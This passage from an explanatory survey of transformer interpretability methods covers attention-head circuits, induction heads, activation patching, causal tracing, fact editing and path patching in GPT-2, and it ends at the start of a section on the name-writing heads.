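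Janiak and colleagues then chose four words whose unembedding columns line up with the first head's output, and wrote prompts that lead to them. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly preferred "bottom" to "top", and attribution gave the head a substantial score. But when they replaced the head's input with 300 random samples of unrelated text, its score hardly changed. The head would have favoured "bottom" in any context, so it can't have been using the cupboard sentence. When they did the same with four other heads that had high scores on these prompts, those scores changed sharply.

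The sum is still correct here, because the erasing heads get negative scores that cancel much of the first head's positive one. It is a mistake, though, to interpret that positive score on its own. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, which cancels a constant preference like this one, and checking the results by activation patching. They showed the problem for one head in one small model, so it is unclear how often it misleads people in larger models.

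Attribution can also miss a component that the prediction depends on. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, some second-layer heads continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came after it. They can find the token to copy only because a first-layer head has copied information about each token to the next position. The first-layer head could have a score of zero and still be essential, because it affects the prediction by changing where the later heads attend.

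## 2021 to 2022: how attention heads work together

Elhage and colleagues studied small models without MLP layers. They multiplied the weight matrices of different heads together to work out which heads use the output of earlier heads, and what for. This let them find heads that direct logit attribution misses.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Besides W_V and W_O, an attention head has two matrices, W_Q and W_K, which determine its attention weights. W_Q turns the stream at the position that receives the information (the destination) into a "query" of 64 numbers. W_K turns the stream at each position the head could copy from (a source) into a "key" of the same length. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score, and a softmax over all the scores for one destination gives the weights.

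The four matrices only ever act in pairs, so two products describe the whole head:

W_QK = W_Q × W_Kᵀ, and the score of source j for destination i is x_i × W_QK × x_jᵀ

W_OV = W_V × W_O, and the vector copied from source j is x_j × W_OV

Vectors are rows here, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and the score leaves out a constant divisor. Running a model with the matrices multiplied out like this would be very slow, but this form makes it clear that the vector copied from a source doesn't depend on the destination.

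In the first layer the stream at each position is still just a token's embedding, a row of the embedding table W_E. So one can put the embedding and unembedding around each product and get a table in terms of tokens:

full QK table = W_E × W_QK × W_Eᵀ

full OV table = W_E × W_OV × W_U

The QK and OV tables each have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In the QK table, the entry for "in" and "keep" is the score that an earlier "keep" gets when the head is at "in". In the OV table, the entry for "keep" and "mind" is the amount the head adds to the logit of "mind" if it puts all its weight on "keep". Researchers can compute both tables without running the model on any text. The tables leave out position, which Elhage and colleagues' models add only when computing queries and keys, so a QK table would not show, for example, that a head always attends to the previous token.

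### Models with no layers and with one

A transformer with no layers embeds a token and then unembeds it, so its logits come from the table W_E × W_U. At best, this direct path approximates bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows the current one.

With one attention layer, the final stream is the embedding plus the outputs of the heads. Multiplying that sum by W_U gives

logits at i = x_i × W_U + Σ over heads h, Σ over j ≤ i of (weight of h on j) × x_j × W_OV(h) × W_U

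where every x is an embedding. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one path from an input token to the logits. The first path is the bigram table again. The others involve a source token, a destination token and an output token, such as "keep … in" followed by "mind", which they call skip-trigrams. A one-layer attention-only model is therefore a bigram table plus a collection of skip-trigrams. The softmax is the only nonlinear step left, and if one records the attention weights from a run and holds them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

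Most heads in the one-layer model copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Some also copy words that are split into tokens differently the second time. "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. At "R", these heads attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used the eigenvalues of each head's OV table to detect copying without searching the table's 2.5 billion entries. An eigenvector of the table is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. When the eigenvalue is positive, the combination raises its own logits. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in 10 of the 12 heads the eigenvalues were mostly positive. This is strong evidence that those heads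 copy on average, but it doesn't prove that they copy every token, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits.

The tables also explain why heads make certain mistakes. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in". Its QK table sets how much "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV table sets what "keep" contributes, so the head can't favour "mind" after one and "bay" after the other. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors. They compare understanding the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, because the model contains no unknown algorithm but has far too many entries for anyone to take in at once.

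### Query, key and value composition

A head in the second layer reads a stream that already contains the first layer's outputs. Let e be the embedding at a position and o what some first-layer head wrote there. The second head's attention score then has four parts:

(e_i + o_i) × W_QK × (e_j + o_j)ᵀ = e_i W_QK e_jᵀ + o_i W_QK e_jᵀ + e_i W_QK o_jᵀ + o_i W_QK o_jᵀ

The first part compares two tokens, as in a one-layer model. The second is query composition (Q-composition), in which the earlier head's output at the destination affects where the later head attends. The third is key composition (K-composition), in which the earlier head's output at a source affects how well that source matches. The last part combines query and key composition.

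In value composition (V-composition), the later head's W_V reads the earlier head's output, so the later head passes on information that the earlier head has already moved. The pair behaves like an extra "virtual attention head", whose attention weights are the product of the two heads' weights and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token would together copy from two tokens back. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses these three categories to decide which connections to cut in a two-layer model trained on sentences like the Mary and John one.

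Elhage and colleagues measured composition by multiplying the first head's OV matrix by the matrix the second head reads with, then dividing the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. A value well above that of random matrices means the second head reads from the directions the first head writes to. In the two-layer model they studied most closely, they reported only K-composition, between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. They later found an error in their software. The corrected figures still show that connection, but two of the second-layer heads also read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

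V-composition mattered little in this model. When the researchers fixed the attention weights and removed every path through two heads, the loss changed only slightly. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, because the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

### The induction circuit

The second-layer heads that use K-composition are the ones that continue repeated text. Elhage and colleagues named them induction heads. After the sequence [A][B] … [A], they raise the logit of [B]. For example, if a text contains "number four, Privet Drive," and later "on Privet", and each word is one token, these heads raise the logit of "Drive".

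First, a previous-token head in layer 1 attends from every position to the one before it and copies what it finds there. It writes this in different directions from those of the ordinary embeddings, so the stream at "Drive" now holds both "this token is Drive" and "the previous token was Privet". The induction head in layer 2 is at the second "Privet". Its query comes from the current token, but its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote:

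| Position | Token | Previous token, as copied by layer 1 | Match with the query "Privet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Privet | , | no |
| 21 | Drive | Privet | yes |
| 22 | , | Drive | no |
| 90 | Privet | on | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 21, and its OV matrix copies the token there, which raises the logit of "Drive". If there is no match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

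In terms of matrices, the part of the score that matters is the K-composition term

e_A × W_QK × (e_A × W_OV(previous))ᵀ

The matching term has to be large whenever the current token equals the stored previous token, whichever token that is. The circuit doesn't need a list of which tokens follow which, so it should work on sequences that never occur in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this with random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right places. They also found that the eigenvalues of both the matching term and the OV tables were strongly positive in all the induction heads, as the explanation predicts.

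A one-layer model can't do this. The score between two positions depends only on the streams at those positions, and in the first layer the stream at "Drive" contains nothing about "Privet".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) report in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that GPT-2 seems to have a second version of the induction head, which uses Q-composition. An early head at the second "Privet" attends to the first one and copies its position, 20. The induction head's query then shifts this forward by one, so the head attends to position 21. This works only if the residual stream contains position vectors, as GPT-2's does. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) shows that a psychological model of how people recall lists can be rewritten as an induction head of this kind. Wang and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 small also uses induction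 heads in the Mary and John task, to signal which name is repeated.

### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues studied how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Because tracing the weights is hard in models with MLP layers, they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the logit of the attended token.

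"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) studied 34 models over the course of training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly, typically between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. It went from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. (A gain of 0.4 nats means that the right token gets about 1.5 times the probability, in a geometric average.) Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

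The changes in individual predictions also fit this explanation. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name appeared again. But they became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen at the same time may still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key before it:

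new key at j = a × (key at j) + (1 − a) × (key at j − 1)

where training sets a between 0 and 1 for each head. This does the previous-token head's job, so even one layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did show the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads also eliminated nearly all in-context learning.

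In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, reported tests of the mechanism in two-layer models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the loss caused by removing the head. Replacing the induction head's attention with attention to exact [A][B] … [A] matches and the first token recovered about 65%. Allowing matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The simple description therefore explains nearly all of the previous-token head's effect, but about a quarter of the induction head's effect remains unexplained.

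Later work on small models supports the account of how the circuit forms. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition scores during training and found that the scores between the two kinds of head rise as induction heads form. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) used a task in which the model must pick the right label from examples in its context. The model first chose between the available labels at random, then suddenly became almost perfect as induction heads appeared. Cutting the first-layer heads' direct connection to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so these heads contributed almost entirely through the second layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a minimal version of such a task, the training time before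 an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

### Weaker evidence in larger models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They rated their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium in small models with MLP layers, where removing a head can disrupt an MLP layer that depended on it. They ran no ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They also had at most 15 training snapshots for these models, so the timing of changes during training is less precise.

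They also offered the plausible alternative that the jump may mark when a model learns to combine heads across layers. Large models have room for many other combinations, which could matter more than induction.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers showed that some induction heads do more than literal copying. One head, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attended to the word in the earlier versions that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with a fruit or an animal. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also copied random sequences, so they met the strict definition of an induction head. These individual examples can't establish how much of in-context learning such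 heads provide.

After the jump, the score was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one, although the larger model is clearly better at using a prompt. Most of its advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, which the score misses because it compares tokens 50 and 500.

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads on such tasks, using 12 models with up to seven billion parameters. The outputs of function-vector heads encode the task, such as "give the opposite". Researchers can identify such a head by shuffling the answers in the examples, inserting the head's average output from intact prompts, and checking whether the right answer becomes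 more likely.

Many heads score fairly high on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt removed the top heads of each kind except those in the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it a lot. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models, though the difference shrank with size. Few-shot accuracy and Olsson and colleagues' measure evidently capture different abilities, and the original hypothesis looks wrong for few-shot learning in these larger models. Induction may still help models develop few-shot learning, since many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training and none changed in the other direction.

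The balance also depends on how a model gets its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared standard models with "grown" models, which start shallow and duplicate their layers during training, and "looped" models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. At three billion parameters, removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt few-shot performance and the prediction of late tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. Most of the strong induction heads in the grown model came from heads that already showed induction early in training, before the layers were copied.

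### What the framework left out

Path expansion requires everything except the attention weights to be linear. Elhage and colleagues ignored normalisation, treating it as a variable rescaling of each path, so the strengths of paths through different layers aren't directly comparable. Omitting MLP layers is more serious. These layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and when one lies between two heads, multiplying the heads' matrices gives only part of the connection. Since many heads interact with MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues estimated that their methods could explain less than a third of a standard transformer.

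The token tables have another limitation. In deeper layers the stream holds much that doesn't correspond to any single token, such as the language of a sentence. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, one of the framework's creators, restated the original results in terms of features, here meaning directions that each stand for one concept. For a feature X, there can be a related feature prev(X), "X was present at the previous token", and another, say(X), which makes the model produce X. The heads then have simple descriptions:

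- A copying head's OV matrix turns X into say(X).
- A previous-token head's OV matrix turns X into prev(X).
- An induction head's QK matrix matches X at the destination with prev(X) at the source, and its OV matrix turns the source's own features into the corresponding say features.

This explains why the eigenvalue tests worked. In a small model, embeddings are roughly the features for single tokens, and the columns of the unembedding are roughly the say features for those tokens. A copying head therefore has large positive values along the diagonal of its OV table, which tends to make the eigenvalues positive. X doesn't have to be a token in the new description, so it can also cover the looser kinds of matching that Olsson and colleagues saw in large models.

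In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. As the model read a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK matrix matched the vowel sound at the end of the line instead of an identical word, but its OV matrix copied the line break as an ordinary induction head's would. They worked this out from the head's features, using methods developed between 2024 and 2026.

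A head can have several jobs, but the framework also encourages people to give it only one. Earlier research had described another head in the same model as measuring the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". These three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. This description was still incomplete, because when they tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, which they had not predicted from its attention patterns or features.

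K-composition still occurred in this much larger model. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a" in "a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written features for Zambia into the stream at "a". The later head used those features in its keys. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

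## 2020 to 2024: testing causes by swapping activations

Lenses and attribution only describe what happened in a run. To find out what a component's output causes, researchers change that output during a run and see how this affects the later layers. The usual method, activation patching, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt.

### The procedure

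A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value. Let all later layers compute as usual.
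5. Repeat step 4 for every component, layer or position of interest.

If LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the score of a patch is

score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch left LD unchanged, and 1 means it restored LD to its clean value. If LD is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and −2 after the patch, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. The score is negative if the patch makes the model favour "Rome" even more.

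The later layers run again, so the score includes a component's indirect effects as well as its direct effect. It can therefore identify heads that attribution misses, such as the previous-token head in an induction circuit. *PatchLens* still teaches this procedure in 2026, with the same two landmarks.

The choice of prompts determines what patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) pairs the Colosseum prompt with several others. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version finds where it handles the language. Patching misses components that do the same thing on both prompts. For example, if one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching won't find whatever makes the model answer with a country.

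### From gender bias to facts

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Suppose a drug for a disease causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a model's output.

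In Vig and colleagues' worked example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. They measured the direct effect by changing "nurse" to "man" while holding one mediator at its value for "nurse". They measured the indirect effect with an activation patch, keeping "nurse" in the prompt but giving the mediator its value for "man".

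They also swapped attention weights on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In GPT-2 small, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six heads they selected were in layers 4 and 5. The direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation analysis to look for where the 48-layer GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They collected 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", instead of writing a second prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings and lowered the average probability of the right answer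 by 18.6 percentage points, from about 27%. Finally, they restored the activations from the noise-free run one place at a time, a method they called causal tracing.

| Restored activation | Position | Layer | Average gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP layers | last token of the subject | around 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention layers | last token of the subject | at their peak there | 1.6 points |
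| Ten attention layers | last token of the prompt | around 32 | about 8 points |

Strong effects at the end of the prompt were unsurprising, since the model makes its prediction there, but the earlier site at the end of the subject was a discovery. Restoring a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once.

Meng and colleagues tested the role of the MLP layers by freezing their outputs to the corrupted values at the subject's last token, then restoring the residual stream there. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention layers did not cause a similar change. The early stream's effect on the answer therefore depends on the middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers retrieve the model's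 stored information about the subject, and later work examined how.

Models with 6 and 20 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, though early attention played a larger role. There were exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the first word, "Windows", was the token that mattered most for naming the manufacturer.

### How the choices change the answer

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated several published experiments with different settings. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they compared two methods, adding noise to the subject and swapping in another subject. Noise gave a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. Swapping gave a peak a fifth to a half as high, which hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping gave the sharper peak.

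Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise breaks mechanisms unrelated to the missing information. In the Mary and John task, heads called Name Movers copy the right name to the end of the sentence. On clean prompts, they put 58% of their attention on that name. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" reversed the two names' roles, but adding noise to the second "John" made these heads split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that direct the Name Movers' attention. This brought the scaled logit difference to 1.04 after a swap, but only to 0.49 after noise.

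The choice of metric affects which positions look important. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, the MLP effects at the subject's last token added up to 1.74 times those at its middle tokens. When they measured the logit difference instead, the ratio was 0.77. So the emphasis on the last subject token depends partly on measuring probability, as Meng and colleagues did.

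Measuring probability can also miss harmful components, such as GPT-2 small's two Negative Name Movers. After a swap, the right name had an average probability of only 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 3 points at most. One head lowered it by 2.2 points, which fell short of Zhang and Nanda's threshold. The logit difference detected both heads. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it can make a patch that merely damages the model look helpful, because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer and the damage can reduce that preference. They suggest checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

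Restoring several layers together can strengthen a weak result. In GPT-2 XL, restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The ten-layer MLP result in causal tracing is therefore a joint effect of the layers and can't be divided among them.

The results also depend on which name is changed. Zhang and Nanda usually found one of the three main Name Movers when they changed the second "John", but nearly every method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary". They recommend swapping tokens where possible, measuring the logit difference, trying single layers before windows of several layers, and corrupting different tokens.

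Researchers can also remove a component's information without a second prompt, by setting its output to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a dataset (mean ablation). Most components' average output isn't zero, so zero ablation also removes a constant that later layers may depend on. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the average may be a vector that no prompt would produce. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, which is a vector the model does compute, but the result depends on which prompt is chosen. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer resample ablation in most situations because it disturbs the model less and lets the experimenter choose what to vary.

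### Restoring and removing

Causal tracing copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. They call the reverse, copying corrupted activations into a clean run, noising. The two methods can find different components.

Suppose component C reads two earlier components, A and B. All three output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If C is an AND gate, it outputs 1 only when both A and B do, and if it is an OR gate, either is enough.

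| Gate | Restore A in the corrupted run | Remove A from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 AND 0 = 0: no change | 0 AND 1 = 0: the behaviour breaks |
| OR | 1 OR 0 = 1: the behaviour returns | 0 OR 1 = 1: no change |

B gives the same results as A. Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. An experimenter who only restores components will therefore miss both inputs of the AND gate, and one who only removes them will miss both inputs of the OR gate.

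Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate an AND gate with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head does nothing because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron recovers the completion because its saved value reflects both words. Removing either the head or the neuron breaks the completion.

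Backup heads behave more like an OR gate. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main Name Movers from GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because other heads took over. Removing the Name Movers together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest. To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove the main heads and then look for heads whose removal matters more than it did in the intact model. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

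### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall by editing the model. Their method, ROME, changes the second matrix of one MLP layer so that the activation for a subject produces a different output. For example, an edit can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, which seemed to support the idea that the middle MLP layers store facts.

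In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better where tracing locates the fact. They used 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. At layer 6, the editing method's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effects raised that to 94.8%.

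Edits worked so well that there may have been little variation in their success to explain. At every tested layer except the last, they achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases, so the high success rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the true answer when noise was added to the subject. That last task closely resembles tracing, but even there tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in success than the choice of layer did.

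Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Layers add information to the stream gradually, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. On this view, tracing finds where the information is during a run, which may not be the best place to change it. But if edits also work in layers where tracing doesn't find the fact, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was there.

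### Patching a single direction

Because components write many things at once, researchers also patch single directions within an activation. To copy the part of a component's activation along a unit vector v from prompt A into prompt B, they compute

patched = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) × v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed without finding anything the model uses. Its toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output is always x. The first number has no effect on the output. The second would, but it is always zero.

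Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the patch did not change the third number, which normally carries the input. Instead, the patch added half of the difference between the two runs' first numbers to the second number, which is normally inactive.

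Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP to make the model treat Mary and John as if they had appeared in the opposite order. Patching this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but patching the whole MLP activation raised it by 8%. Most of the direction's effect depended on a component that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Without that component, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same test. Patching it lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after a similar correction.

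They also showed that editing a fact with a method like ROME is roughly equivalent to patching one direction. An edit might therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of the point about the toy network. If one rotates its hidden activations, the supposedly false direction becomes the one that carries the input, so which direction counts as false depends on the choice of coordinates. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation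 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

The MLP might also contain two real signals that normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues thought this unlikely, because it would require such a pair in almost every MLP layer between two communicating heads. Either way, patching the whole component is a quick check. If that has no effect, a successful patch along one direction doesn't show that the component normally contributes to the behaviour.

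### Interactions between components

In the AND and OR examples, A's effect depends on B. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this dependence for components in real models. For any component,

effect of removing it = effect of restoring it + interaction

The interaction is the part of the effect that depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. It is +1 for an input to the AND gate (1 = 0 + 1) and −1 for an input to the OR gate (0 = 1 − 1).

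They ran 1,000 pairs of Mary and John prompts through GPT-2 small, using three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Restoring head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), a Name Mover, raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, so it ranked twelfth by removal. The interaction, which is the removal effect minus the restoration effect, was −2.281. Removing heads that help detect the repeated name had a large effect, but restoring one alone did almost nothing in a prompt where no name repeats, so neither ranking is complete.

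The rankings agree better when the prompts are more alike. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, their rank correlation was 0.996. With three unrelated names it was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. This explains why direct and indirect effects nearly added up for Vig and colleagues, whose attention experiments changed one pronoun.

Groups of heads interact too. Removing the 26 heads in the published circuit for this task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads favour the correct name when the circuit is intact but the wrong name when it is removed. Single-head scores can't predict this, and testing every combination is impossible in a large model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest using the interactions to decide which groups to test.

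Interactions aren't always large, though. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, asked whether a head's measured effect stays the same after an earlier head changes. Patching the two heads separately generally can't answer this, because the later head recomputes its output when only the earlier one is patched, and the earlier head keeps its clean output when only the later one is patched. The experimenter has to change the earlier head and then compare two outputs of the later head. Kadu and colleagues did this for pairs of heads in the Mary and John circuit. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the effect of the later head, a Name Mover, by only 2.62% of its usual size. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory. It is compatible with the large interaction for head 9.9, because they changed one earlier head while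 Vaidvanathan and colleagues changed the whole prompt.

Patching a whole component also doesn't show how its effect reaches the output. Head A may affect the logits only through head B, or it may affect them directly while B reads A's output and adjusts the result. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, but path patching can, because it patches only chosen connections between components.

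## 2022: a full circuit for choosing the right name in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They started at the logits, found the attention heads that write the answer there, and then traced the earlier heads those depend on, step by step, back to the names in the prompt. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. To their knowledge, this was the largest end-to-end attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model.

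### The prompts and the baseline

Wang and colleagues built the prompts from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] had a long argument, and afterwards [B] said to", each with a second version that swapped the first two names. They filled the templates with 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. The right answer is always the name that appears once. The task is usually called indirect object identification, or IOI, because the missing name is the indirect object of a verb such as "gave". A person could solve it by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. GPT-2 small does it well, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

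For each prompt, Wang and colleagues made a partner with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer. They used activations from these partners as the replacements in path patching. For mean ablation, they averaged the partners' activations separately for each template, so that every position kept its grammatical role. Averaging over the original prompts would have removed too little, because the averages would still carry the information that some name was repeated, though not which one.

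### Path patching step by step

Path patching measures how much one head (the sender) affects a chosen receiver without going through any other attention head. The receiver can be the final residual stream, or the query, key or value input of some later heads. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the three-name prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
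3. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from run 1, and hold all other heads at their outputs from run 2. Let the MLP layers and the normalisation recompute, and save what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, overwriting only the receiver's input with the value saved in run 3. Let everything after it compute as usual, and record the logit difference.

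In run 3 the other heads' outputs stay fixed, so the change can't reach the receiver through them. Run 4 then shows how the receiver's altered input affects the prediction. When the receiver is the final stream, only the last normalisation and the unembedding come after it, so run 3 already shows this effect. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Path patching distinguishes heads that affect the logits directly from heads that affect them only through other heads, which ordinary patching does not. If head A affects the logits only through head B, patching the path from A to the final residual stream leaves the logits unchanged, but patching the path from A to B's query, key or value changes them. A "direct" effect here still includes anything that passes through later MLP layers, so it is broader than the score from direct logit attribution. *Localizing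 Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed the technique into a general formalism. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this formalism handles any number of paths.

### Heads that write the name

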